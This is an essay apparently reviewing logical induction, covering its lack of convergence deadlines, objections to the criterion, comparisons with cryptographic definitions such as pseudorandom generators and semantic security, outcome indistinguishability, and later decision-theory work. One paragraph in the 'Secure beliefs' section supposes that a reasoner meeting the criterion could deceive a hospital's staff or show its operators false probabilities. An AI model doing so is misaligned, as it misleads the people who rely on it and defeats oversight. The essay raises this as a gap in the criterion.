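The proof that LIA works limits how much a trader can win. The firm's total gain is below $1, and its other accounts lose at most $2 in total, so an account with weight w can never gain more than 3/w dollars. For example, the trader from the proof of provability induction buys theorems priced below 90 cents, one at a time. It never risks more than 90 cents, so the $1 limit on its account never restricts its trades. If it is number 100 on the list, its account has weight 2⁻¹⁰¹ and can gain at most about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

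That bound is finite but far too large to be useful, and it sets no date by which the mistakes will stop. At 10 cents a theorem, the trader could make about 10³² purchases before the reasoner learned. While one proof is pending, which may take an enormous number of days, the reasoner can misprice every other theorem on the list without this trader profiting from them.

For single theorems, nobody can supply a general deadline. Suppose that a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if PA proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the program could then be used to decide whether PA proves any given sentence A:

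1. Search for a proof of A, and at the same time compute A's price on later and later days.
2. If A is provable, the search finds a proof, and the price never breaks a deadline.
3. If A is not provable, non-dogmatism keeps its limit price below $1. For some small enough margin, the price is therefore still too low after the deadline, and the program can observe this.

One of these two things must eventually happen, so the program would always get an answer. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no program can compute the deadlines.

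This argument applies to any computable reasoner, not only LIA, whose probabilities approach 1 on theorems and stay below 1 in the limit on everything else. A reasoner that gave every sentence probability 0 until it saw a proof would have the same problem, since no computable function bounds the length of a theorem's shortest proof. Garrabrant and colleagues still expect a trade-off between the time a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, and they leave measuring it to others.

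### Replacing any finite number of days

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it can be exploited. If a trader exploits the original market, the same trades would exploit the altered one, because all but finitely many of them have the same value there. But the same trader may not make those trades in the altered market, because its formulas can refer to early prices forever. Suppose a trader buys P₁(A) shares of some sentence every day, where P₁(A) is A's price on day 1. If that price was 50 cents and you change it to zero, the trader never buys anything.

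Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by giving the trader "false reports". They replace every reference to an altered price in the trader's code with the original price, written as a constant. There are finitely many altered days, and each day's list has finitely many prices other than zero, so the code stays finite and fast. The trader then places the same orders in both markets. Its net worth in the two differs only because of its trades on the altered days, and by at most a fixed amount. So if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains unlimited in one market, the same is true in the other.

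A program could therefore publish random prices for the first trillion days, use LIA's prices from then on, and meet the criterion. A program that copied LIA for a trillion days and then priced everything at 50 cents forever would fail it. Prices from the first trillion days are not enough to determine whether a program meets the criterion.

It is still possible to prove that a reasoner meets the criterion, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for LIA with a theorem about its code. But tests of the reasoner's answers cannot replace such a proof, and the proof doesn't imply that any particular answer is good. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for an ideal that would explain why a system should work when tests could not cover everything it might do. The criterion provides such an explanation only for long-run behaviour.

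### Which limit prices are possible

A logical inductor's limit prices do not capture what is good about it, even though its prices on any finite set of days do not affect whether it meets the criterion. The limit prices are coherent, and a reasoner who had them would know every theorem. But they vary from one inductor to another and, surprisingly, do not meet the criterion themselves.

A logical inductor that isn't tied to a theory helps when comparing limits. *what are universal inductors again* describes one, called a universal inductor, which prices claims about an infinite string of bits. You can make each bit stand for a sentence of PA or of set theory, condition on the bits for sentences already proved, and read off the probabilities of the other sentences. The theorem on learning new axioms implies that the result is a logical inductor over that theory.

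There are only countably many programs, and so only countably many logical inductors, which means that most coherent probability distributions are not the limit of any inductor. But for any distribution over infinite bit strings, any finite number of bits and any margin, there is a universal inductor whose limit prices match the distribution on those bits to within that margin. In this sense, the criterion hardly restricts what an inductor ends up believing about any finite set of questions that the axioms leave open.

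The match can't always extend to all events at once. Suppose your distribution is certain of one infinite string, and no program can produce that string, even by guessing each bit and correcting the guess finitely many times. If an inductor's limit prices were close to your distribution on every event, they would give that string more than half of the probability. A program could then keep computing the inductor's prices and guess whichever value of each bit currently looked likelier, and each guess would eventually settle on the right value. This contradicts the assumption, so no inductor has such limit prices.

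A forum author who writes as Diffractor found a more troubling fact, which had appeared by April 2018. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market with the same prices every day is never a logical inductor. If a reasoner could skip to the end and use her limit prices from the first day, a trader could exploit her. (The limit prices are not computable, so they fail the definition of a market anyway, but the argument applies even if we ignore that.)

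The proof uses an endless series of sentences that behave like fair coins. There are 2ᵐ possible sequences for the first m results. Each has a claim that it is the correct one, and exactly one of these claims is true. If the prices of the claims didn't add up to $1, a trader could profit every day from the difference. The prices therefore add up to $1, so at least one claim costs at most 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

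Each day, the trader sells whatever it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next claim in the list. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back, and it never has more than $1 at risk. With fair coins, its dollar buys 2 shares of "the first toss is heads", and later 4 shares of "the first two are heads" and 8 of "the first three are heads". In the world where every toss is heads, these holdings are worth $1, $3 and $7 more than it paid, and this profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

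A real logical inductor avoids this because its prices still move. Either the unlikely claims cost more on the day the trader buys them, so it never gets enough shares, or the trader has to sell for less than it paid, and these losses grow without limit.

Diffractor concluded that the criterion seems too strong, since it rejects even the beliefs that a logical inductor is approaching. Diffractor separates the criterion's demand that no trader can make a sure profit from its demand that the reasoner not underprice anything so badly that a trader could buy it and be rich in some possible world. Diffractor blames the second demand, because it counts gains in worlds that the reasoner rightly considers infinitely unlikely. The world where the trader gets rich may not even have a finite description. If a program could list the results in that world, the theorem on non-dogmatism would keep the prices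 of the claims about it above some fixed level.

The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. The first requires the worlds in which a trader gains without limit to have positive total probability under some suitable measure. The second requires the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity in some world. Diffractor's trader does not meet the second requirement, since it is down $1 on most days and only occasionally far ahead.

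Another forum member replies that the second change wouldn't help. A trader could look for longer and longer combinations of claims, each including the one before, where the nth costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It would spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth combination and keep its shares. If all the claims are true, every purchase pays at least $1, so the trader's net worth grows to infinity after it has spent at most $1. The reply only sketches this argument, which seems right apart from the work needed to make the orders continuous. The reply also corrects the original proof, which used consistency statements as its coins. Some of these statements imply others, so not every series of results is possible, but self-referential sentences can take their place.

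In a later discussion, one commenter called the result troubling, and a researcher replied that it was puzzling but far from damning. He recalled unpublished work on a weaker criterion that some constant prices satisfy. As he remembered it, any single method that met the weaker criterion for every deductive process would also meet the original one. If that is correct, the only additional methods the weaker criterion would admit are those made for particular deductive processes, which have no need to learn. Without a published proof, the objection still stands against the criterion as a description of ideal beliefs, but it has less force against the criterion as a description of learning, because no reasoner with limited time ever has the limit prices.

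### Computable in the limit and no better

Even a reasoner with unlimited time couldn't compute the limit prices, and a recent theorem shows exactly how far from computable they are. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two requirements for a theory of inductive reasoning: it should cover a language rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. They assume that the language includes arithmetic, and ask how accessible the probabilities can be if they respect provability. Respecting provability here means obeying two of the laws that limit prices obey: PA's theorems have probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B) if PA proves that A and B exclude each other.

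They show that such probabilities can be computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each sentence that converges to the sentence's probability. For example, one can go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case one accepts its negation. A program can't always determine whether a refutation exists, but it can assume that none does and correct its guesses if it finds one. It revises its guess for each sentence only finitely many times. Giving accepted sentences probability 1 and the others probability 0 meets both conditions. Averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1, which can change as evidence comes in.

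Their other theorem shows that we can't do better. No program can approach all the probabilities from below, with every guess a lower bound, and none can approach them all from above. If a program could do either, it could construct a complete, consistent theory extending PA, which Gödel's work rules out.

Mercier and colleagues do not cite *Logical Induction*, so the following connection is an inference. A logical inductor's limit prices meet both of their conditions, and the daily prices are computable and converge to them. The limit prices are therefore one of the distributions whose existence they prove in their first theorem. Their second theorem implies that no program can compute the limit prices of any logical inductor, or even approach them from a known side. This limitation applies to every distribution that respects provability in PA, so a better algorithm could not remove it.

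Mercier and colleagues think such probabilities are useless in practice. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They accept that statisticians often rely on results that hold only in the limit, but point out that those results come with rates of convergence. For example, if you toss a coin 10,000 times, a standard inequality guarantees a less than 1 in 1,000 chance that the share of heads is more than two percentage points from the coin's true bias. No comparable guarantee bounds how far a limit-computable probability is from its limit after 10,000 steps.

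The theorems on timely learning partly address this complaint because they concern the computable prices on day n, not the limit. A program could converge while ignoring every theorem until it found a proof, but a logical inductor eventually prices theorems near $1 as fast as an efficient program can list them.

Mercier and colleagues say they don't yet know how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*" without knowing every theorem. A logical inductor's daily prices seem to be roughly what they are looking for, since each day's prices are computable and their violations of the laws of probability are gradually corrected over time.

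But "eventually" has the same weakness that they find in limits. The theorems on timely learning give no bound on when the inductor learns a pattern. A statistician can work out that 10,000 tosses are enough, but someone using a logical inductor has no comparable way to work out from these theorems whether it has learned a pattern by day 10,000, even though they can prove that it will learn it.

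## How the criterion compares with cryptographic definitions of security

Like the logical induction criterion, standard cryptographic definitions only make guarantees that hold eventually. They guarantee nothing at any particular key length, only at all lengths beyond some unstated point, and engineers still rely on them to protect bank payments. If the logical induction criterion is a definition of this kind, its lack of deadlines looks less unusual. The two are similar in structure, but there is little sign that the criterion was derived directly from cryptographic definitions. In their survey of related work, Garrabrant and colleagues go from Bernoulli and Boole to prediction markets without naming a cryptographic definition, and they present the criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books.

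### A pseudorandom generator, defined in full

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that passes for random. Two people who share a secret seed can each compute the long string and use it to scramble their messages.

It is hard to define "passes for random". A classic generator starts from a number x and repeatedly replaces it with the remainder of ax + b after division by n. If a, b and n are chosen well, the numbers come out well mixed. But Joan Plumstead showed that an observer who knows none of the three can still infer the sequence, so the generator cannot protect encrypted messages. Passing a list of statistical tests therefore doesn't show that a generator is secure, because the list may omit a test that the generator would fail.

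Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, started from the idea that randomness depends on the observer's computing power. They imagine a man betting on a fair coin. He wins half the time whether he bets before the toss or while the coin is in the air, although by then its motion determines how it will land. A pocket calculator doesn't help him, because the coin lands before he can start. But with a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed and momentum, he might win 51% of the time. Similarly, a late digit of pi looks random only to a reasoner who lacks the time to compute it.

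Andrew Yao turned this idea into a general definition in 1982. One can read it as a game against a tester, also called a distinguisher, which is any efficient procedure that tries to tell the generator's output from real randomness:

1. Someone picks a seed of k random bits and keeps it secret.
2. The tester receives a long string, which is either the generator's output on that seed or the result of tossing a fair coin for each bit.
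3. The tester, which may contain the generator's code, answers 1 or 0.

The number k is the security parameter. The tester's advantage is

|Pr(it answers 1 on the generator's string) − Pr(it answers 1 on the random string)|.

A tester that ignores the string has advantage 0. A tester can do much better against the classic generator by inferring the rule from the first numbers and answering 1 if the rest of the string follows it. This tester almost always answers 1 on the generator's strings and almost never on random ones, so its advantage is close to 1.

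The generator is secure if every polynomial-size tester has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every polynomial Q, the advantage is below 1/Q(k) for all sufficiently large k. The tester for seeds of length k is a circuit, and "polynomial-size" means that its number of logic gates grows no faster than some polynomial in k. An advantage of 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not. A tester with an advantage of 1/k¹⁰ could test roughly k²⁰ fresh strings, which still takes polynomial time, and become fairly sure which source they came from.

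Blum and Micali's own test covers only attackers who see the first bits of the output and try to guess the next one. A generator passes if no polynomial-size attacker is right with probability 1/2 + 1/Q(k) or more, again for every polynomial Q and all sufficiently large k. Yao proved that a generator passes this next-bit test if and only if it passes every polynomial-size test. So if any efficient procedure can tell the output from random, some efficient procedure can guess a next bit better than chance.

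Blum and Micali also showed how to build such a generator. It needs a function f that permutes a set of numbers, and a yes-or-no question B about a number. Given x, it must be easy to compute f(x) and to answer B about f(x). But someone who sees only f(x) must be unable to answer B about it noticeably better than by guessing. The generator picks a random x, computes f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, and outputs the answers to B for these numbers in reverse order.

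This works because a program that could predict the next bit could also be used to answer B about a number y. From y you can compute f(y), f(f(y)) and so on, and answer B about each of them. Those answers, in reverse order, look like the beginning of the generator's output, and the next bit is the answer for y. The program would therefore answer a question that, by assumption, no efficient program can answer.

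Blum and Micali's generator relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. For example, 2 to the 6th power leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. Recovering the exponent 6 from 9 is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a fast method on ordinary computers when the divisor is a prime with many hundreds of digits. Any efficient predictor for the generator would provide such a method.

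The proof of security therefore depends on an unproved assumption. A k-bit seed gives at most 2ᵏ outputs, so a tester with unlimited time could try every seed and tell a 2k-bit output from a random string almost without error. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, an efficient tester could do the same. The assumption is hard to avoid because a proof that secure generators exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, a well-known open problem in mathematics.

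According to the National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992), secure generators, secure private-key ciphers and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) either all exist or none do, and whether they exist was the field's central unsolved question. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which applies these ideas to machine learning, still treats the existence of one-way functions as a conjecture.

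### Semantic security

A cipher has to hide messages, so it needs its own definition of security. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali objected that the public-key ciphers of the time relied only on functions that are hard to reverse without a secret. Such a function might still be easy to reverse on ordinary English sentences, and an eavesdropper who can't recover a whole message may still learn something about it, such as the suit of a card in a poker game played over the telephone.

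The definition of semantic security compares two games. In the first, an eavesdropper has to guess some fact about a message without seeing the message or its encryption. If she knows that 70% of a bank's messages are approvals, her best strategy is to guess "approval" every time, and she is right 70% of the time. In the second, she knows the encryption method, chooses which fact to guess, and sees the encrypted message. The cipher is semantically secure if no polynomial-size eavesdropper can score more than negligibly higher in the second game than in the first. Very roughly, intercepting the encrypted message doesn't help her efficiently compute anything about its contents.

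Goldwasser and Micali proved that polynomial security implies semantic security. Polynomial security requires that no efficient procedure can find two messages whose encryptions an efficient eavesdropper can tell apart. This rules out every public-key cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because an eavesdropper can encrypt both messages herself and compare the results with the ciphertext she intercepted. Their own cipher therefore uses randomness, so each message has many possible encryptions.

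### What the definitions share

Semantic security and the logical induction criterion both relax an unattainable ideal by limiting the opponent's running time, to get a standard that someone might meet. In the 1940s Shannon defined perfect secrecy, under which seeing the encrypted message does not change the probability of any message. This requires a key as long as all the messages you will ever send. Goldwasser and Micali describe their definition as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid every Dutch book, so Garrabrant and colleagues considered only betting strategies that an efficient program can generate.

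Limiting the opponents to efficient programs also makes it unnecessary to list them. A pseudorandom generator must withstand efficient attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a logical inductor must learn patterns that nobody has noticed if an efficient program can bet on them.

Both definitions imply properties that they don't mention, and the proofs are similar. Blum and Micali show that a secure generator's output rarely falls quickly into a repeating cycle. If it did so for a noticeable share of seeds, a predictor could check at a well-chosen point in the sequence whether the bits so far are repeating. It would guess that the cycle continues if they are, and toss a coin otherwise. This would beat 50% by a noticeable margin, so the generator would fail the next-bit test. The proof that a logical inductor's prices converge follows the same plan, with a trader that buys low and sells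 high in place of the predictor.

Cryptographic definitions of security are supported by an equivalence result that the logical induction criterion lacks. By 1986 there were three formal definitions of security for public-key ciphers, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Yao, and Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, showed that they are essentially equivalent. Because the definitions have different starting points, their equivalence is some evidence that the class of ciphers they define is a natural one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their criterion implies many good properties, but not that a reasoner with those properties must meet the criterion.

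### Who has more computing power

*On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness (Extended Version)* (2024) describes the standard approach, in which the honest parties and the attackers are all probabilistic polynomial-time algorithms, meaning efficient programs that may toss coins. But the attacker usually has much more time than the honest parties. Goldwasser and Micali's cipher takes about l × k² steps to encrypt a message of l bits, while an attacker may take k¹⁰ or k¹⁰⁰ steps. The designer publishes the method once, and it then has to withstand faster machines.

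Logical induction reverses the usual arrangement in cryptography, where an attacker may use more computation than the defender. A logical inductor over PA needs more than polynomial time, so it is slower to compute than any trader it defends against. In LIA, the market maker also receives the traders' order formulas before it sets the day's prices. A cipher designer in the same position would see the code of every attack before choosing that day's encryption, and could use more computing time than the attackers.

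The existence proof for logical inductors needs no unproved assumption, because LIA does not depend on any problem being hard for the traders. It can search for as long as it takes to find prices they cannot beat. The traders are also more limited than cryptographic testers in one respect, because their orders have to change gradually with the prices, while a tester may reverse its answer because of a single bit.

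A logical inductor also has no secret, whereas Blum and Micali's generator has a secret seed. Everything else about the generator is public, but an attacker cannot store its output in advance because the seed is random. A trader may contain the logical inductor's entire program, but it doesn't have time to run it.

The criterion could not cover the kind of attacker that Blum and Micali consider, who may use a different circuit for each k even if no program could work out which circuit to use. Suppose a trader likewise received two bits of advice each day from a source with no limit on its computing time. The first bit records whether today's price for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" will be below 50 cents. The trader could then win every bet on such sentences, like a trader with enough time to run the market's program. The second bit records whether the trader's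 previous bet has settled, so the trader can wait for that before betting again and never have more than $1 at stake. This trader would exploit every market over PA, however long the market took to compute its prices. The criterion can be met only because a single efficient program has to generate all of a trader's orders.

### One game that never ends

A cryptographic definition describes a separate game for each value of the security parameter k. The designer picks k before anyone attacks, and a larger k makes attacks harder while adding only modestly to the user's work. Logical induction has a single game that goes on forever. The day number n limits how long a trader may compute, much as k limits a tester, but nobody can set n in advance, so if the prices are not yet good enough, the reasoner can only wait.

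Taken literally, the cryptographic definitions also guarantee nothing at any fixed size. A pseudorandom generator that outputs only zeros for every seed shorter than a trillion bits, and works properly on longer seeds, counts as secure. Similarly, a market can have random prices for a trillion days and still satisfy the criterion.

Cryptographers avoid this with concrete security, which means stating actual numbers. *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, defines a (t, ε)-generator, for one fixed seed length, as a generator against which no test that runs for at most t steps has an advantage of ε or more.

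Proofs like Blum and Micali's can supply such numbers, because they show how much work it takes to convert one attack into another. Their proof turns a predictor that beats 50% by e into a program that computes discrete logarithms in expected time polynomial in k and 1/e. If you assume that discrete logarithms of a given size take a minimum number of steps, you can derive a limit on how well any predictor of a given speed can do.

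The closest equivalent in logical induction comes from the proof that LIA works, which shows that an account with weight w can never gain more than 3/w dollars. This limits a trader's winnings over all time, but it doesn't limit the error in any price on a given day.

In one special case, the criterion does require a quantity to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. The trader described earlier compares the prices of A and "not not A", buys the cheaper and sells the other. If the gap is d dollars and the trader multiplies its usual order by nᶜ on day n, it gains nᶜ × d² dollars that day without any risk. If the gap is at least 1/nᵃ on infinitely many days, for some whole number a, then a trader with c = 2a gains at least $1 on each of those days, so it exploits the market. In a logical inductor, the gap must therefore eventually stay below 1/nᵃ for every a, which makes it negligible.

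This works because the trader's profit is immediate and certain, so it can place enormous orders. A trader that buys a theorem before its proof arrives could lose what it paid in some world not yet ruled out, so it has to limit its total stake. The same argument therefore gives no rate at which the error in those prices must shrink.

| | Pseudorandom generator | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
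| Object of the definition | A public program with a secret random seed | An endless series of price lists, with no secret |
| Opponents | All polynomial-size circuits | All polynomial-time programs that write continuous orders |
| How an opponent wins | An advantage of at least 1/Q(k), for some polynomial Q, at infinitely many k | Unlimited possible gains with limited possible losses |
| Who has more computing time | The opponent | The market |
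| Existence | Unproved, and would imply P ≠ NP | Proved for every deductive process |
| Numbers at a fixed size | Available through concrete security | None for the accuracy of prices |

Neither definition depends on polynomial time in particular. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists cryptographic constructions that rely on smaller differences in computing power, beginning with Ralph Merkle's 1978 construction, which resists attackers limited to quadratic time. The paper uses the usual polynomial limit in its argument but suggests that many other differences in computing power probably matter in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues are similarly flexible about the limit on traders.

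### Betting against a sequence

In some respects, the criterion more closely resembles definitions from other fields, such as the theory of algorithmic randomness, which studies when a single sequence counts as random. Shen's *Randomness Tests* explains that ordinary probability theory has no such notion, because all strings of n fair coin tosses are equally probable. Yet anyone who tests whether a coin is fair has to decide which strings would convince her that it isn't.

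Andrey Kolmogorov defined a string as random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Blum and Micali thought program length was an unnatural measure from the viewpoint of computational complexity, since a short program may take an extremely long time to run.

Another standard definition of randomness uses gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets any part of her money on each bit of an infinite sequence in turn, at even odds. The sequence counts as random if no computable betting strategy lets her wealth grow without limit. Some versions allow only polynomial-time strategies.

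This gambling game is very close to the definition of exploitation. Both are endless, with limited losses, unlimited gains and no deadline. The gambler always bets at even odds, so success shows that something is wrong with the sequence, whereas in logical induction the truths are given and a trader's success shows that something is wrong with the odds. The gambler also learns the result of each bet before placing the next. A trader may hold shares that no proof will ever settle, so exploitation has to be defined over all the worlds not yet ruled out.

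Garrabrant and colleagues note that if tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences in a sequence were true, the sequence would almost surely be pseudorandom in their sense, with a frequency equal to the coin's bias. They add in a footnote that their theorems don't cover this case, because the theorems require axioms that a program can list.

### Generators that are slower than their tests

Some pseudorandom generators can be slower than their testers. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed one kind for removing coin tosses from programs. You run the program on the generator's output for each k-bit seed and take the majority answer. Since this already takes 2ᵏ runs, the generator can spend about 2ᵏ steps on each output without changing the total much. That can be longer than the running time of the program it has to fool.

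Because the whole procedure has to be reasonably fast, Nisan and Wigderson still needed the unproved assumption that some problem solvable in exponential time is hard for small circuits. Without the speed requirement, no assumption is necessary. There are only finitely many testers with at most s logic gates, and a counting argument shows that, for any ε > 0, some list of roughly (s log s)/ε² strings looks random to all of them to within ε. A program can find such a list by checking every candidate list against every tester.

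LIA sets its prices by a similar brute-force search. So logical inductors provably exist, while secure ciphers may not, mostly because the definition allows the market unlimited computing time, not because anyone has solved a problem that cryptographers couldn't.

### Defining good predictions by a cryptographic test

The definition closest in spirit to logical induction appeared four years later, in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Dwork, Kim and colleagues ask what it means to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. She will either survive or not, and if the doctors know enough about her, no other patient matches her exactly, so there is no group of identical patients whose survival rate could be 70%. Her outcome may already be determined, but nobody has the information or computing power to work it out. A similar question is what it means to give a 10% chance to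 each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi.

Outcome indistinguishability uses a game like Yao's. A tester receives a patient's record and an outcome, which is either what really happened to the patient or the result of a coin toss weighted by the predictor's probability for that patient. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a given class of testers and a margin ε, if each tester's probability of answering 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases.

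Suppose 20% of patients smoke, 40% of the smokers survive, and the predictor gives smokers a 70% chance of survival on average. A tester can answer 1 whenever the patient is a smoker who survived. It answers 1 for 8% of the real outcomes and 14% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 6 percentage points, and the predictor fails for ε = 1%.

Now suppose that exactly half of the patients are certain to survive and the rest certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival then passes every efficient test, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. The same reasoning justifies a logical inductor in giving 10% to each possible value of a late digit of pi.

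Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with a medical board auditing a prediction program:

- The board sees only patients and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- It can ask the program about any patient it likes.
- It can read the program's code.

At the second level, the definition is essentially equivalent to multi-calibration, an earlier idea from research on fair algorithms, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups of people as well as overall. The theorems on logical inductors are similar in that they concern the average error on every set of sentences that an efficient method can pick out.

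The results about the computing resources required are also similar. A suitable predictor exists at every level, however complicated the process that produces the outcomes. At the first two levels, its size is at most a constant times s/ε², where s is the size of the testers. For testers with 1,000 logic gates and a margin of 5%, this is a constant times 400,000 gates. If the testers can query the program or read its code, the predictor given by the known construction is much larger, growing like s × q^(constant/ε²) when each tester makes q queries. Dwork and colleagues also prove, under plausible assumptions, that no construction at these levels can keep the predictor's size polynomial in both the testers' size and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the program, since historical predictions alone allow only weaker tests.

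Like a logical inductor, a predictor that withstands such powerful tests has to use more computation than the tests do. But the predictor has a size and an error margin, and logical induction has no counterpart to either. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how many examples a learner needs to find such a predictor.

Logical induction covers a much broader subject than outcome indistinguishability. The basic version of outcome indistinguishability assumes that the cases being predicted, such as patients, are drawn at random from a fixed population, which isn't true of mathematical claims. Mathematical claims imply and contradict each other, some are about the reasoner's own probabilities, and some will never have an outcome. For these reasons, outcome indistinguishability couldn't simply replace the logical induction criterion,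 even though it is closer to cryptographic definitions of security.

### Secure beliefs

Goldwasser and Micali point out that the meaning of security depends on how the adversary can behave. Their adversary is a passive line-tapper who knows the encryption method and the likely messages, listens in, and computes. An engineer can ask whether this describes the real threats to a telephone line, and should worry if somebody might also alter the messages. This question doesn't arise for the traders in the logical induction criterion, because nobody expects polynomial-time programs to bet against an AI system. Garrabrant and colleagues use the traders to detect bad beliefs.

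A cipher that meets its security definition protects the people who use it. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient strategy can exploit a reasoner's probabilities in the long run, but it does not restrict what the reasoner wants or does. A reasoner that meets it could use its accurate beliefs to run a hospital well or to deceive the hospital's staff. It could even show its operators false probabilities, because the criterion applies only to the ones it computes. Logical induction treats the AI system as the party under attack. A cryptography-style definition of safe behaviour would probably have to treat the system as the possible attacker and limit what it could do to the people who rely on it.

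## What later research has built on logical induction

The logical induction criterion constrains a reasoner's beliefs but not its actions, so researchers soon tried to build a theory of decisions on it. Their first attempts used logical inductors exactly as Garrabrant and colleagues had defined them. Most later work based on the criterion keeps only its form, in which many efficient programs compete with limited funds, and changes what they compete over. A few recent papers cite the criterion without building on it.

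### Five dollars or ten

One obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to use it to estimate the expected reward conditional on each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that an agent that does this can fail to choose $10 over $5.

He describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money, and no other trader has enough to move the prices. Every day, this trader bets that taking the $5 is worth $5 and that taking the $10 is worth nothing. The bet about the $10 is conditional, so the trader gets its stake back if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is then correct, it gets back its stake on the $10, and it can do the same thing the next day.

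This market still meets the criterion, which hardly restricts what a reasoner concludes from a supposition that almost never comes true. Another researcher replied under the post that the agent would choose correctly if the inductor's prices were always propositionally consistent and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. But that works because the agent can prove what each bill is worth, and the logical inductor was meant to handle choices whose results can't be proved in time.

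Garrabrant also considered making the agent explore by taking any action to which the inductor gives a probability below, say, 1%. The trader backing the false belief about the $10 then loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 about 99% of the time. But a machine that deliberately takes its worst option in one decision out of a hundred could be disastrous.

Exploration can also lead the agent to a worse choice when its reward depends on a prediction of its action. Suppose the agent scores 5 or 10 points for the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability the inductor gave to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 scores about 105. But the inductor can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent then takes, and the 10 always appears to be worth 5 points more. The agent learns to take the 10 and scores about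 11.

The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Garrabrant argues that an exploring agent will learn to defect against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it, because its random defections are profitable when the opponent doesn't predict them.

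His other obstacle involves knowledge that the agent would be better off not using. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and a much more powerful predictor does not. After heads, the agent gets up to 100 extra points, in proportion to the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5 after tails. Always taking the 10 scores 10 points. Taking the 10 after heads and the 5 after tails scores 110 and 5, which is 57.5 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent can't change what it would have done after tails, and after tails it has no reason to care about the bonus, so it always takes the 10. Before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to the better policy, so it would prefer to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent.

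Updateless decision theory solves this problem for an ordinary Bayesian reasoner. The agent picks a complete policy using the probabilities it had before it learned anything, then follows it. A logical inductor has no suitable starting point, because its early prices can be incoherent and its later ones don't come from conditioning on evidence. Garrabrant notes that universal inductors were an attempt to provide one but don't work for this purpose.

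### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) is the fullest adaptation of the logical induction criterion to decision-making that I know of. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer still test a reasoner against every efficient program, but their programs recommend actions instead of trading shares. They avoid asking what reward an untaken action would have given.

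They start with a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent's own program takes the 50 cents in this problem, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent knows which option it will take. If it will take the 50 cents, the other option is worth $1, so it should switch. If it will take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 50 cents.

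In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each with finitely many options. In each round it picks an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a given set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

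- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, one of two things is true. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent keeps testing it by choosing what it recommends, and the rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

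When a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent can reject it only if its record is bad and getting worse.

Suppose an agent chooses in each round between a stated sum and a ticket that pays $1 if a certain remote binary digit of pi is 1. The stated sum alternates between 30 and 70 cents, and no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. The hypothesis "take the sum" promises the stated sum and always delivers it, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least that sum. The hypothesis "take the ticket" can promise 49 cents and earn more than that on average, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 49 cents, and by the same argument at least 49.9 cents. Its estimates must therefore average about 60 cents. The agent is not allowed to overestimate its earnings on average, so it must earn about 60 cents a round. It can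 do this only by taking the ticket when the sum is 30 cents and the sum when it is 70 cents, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

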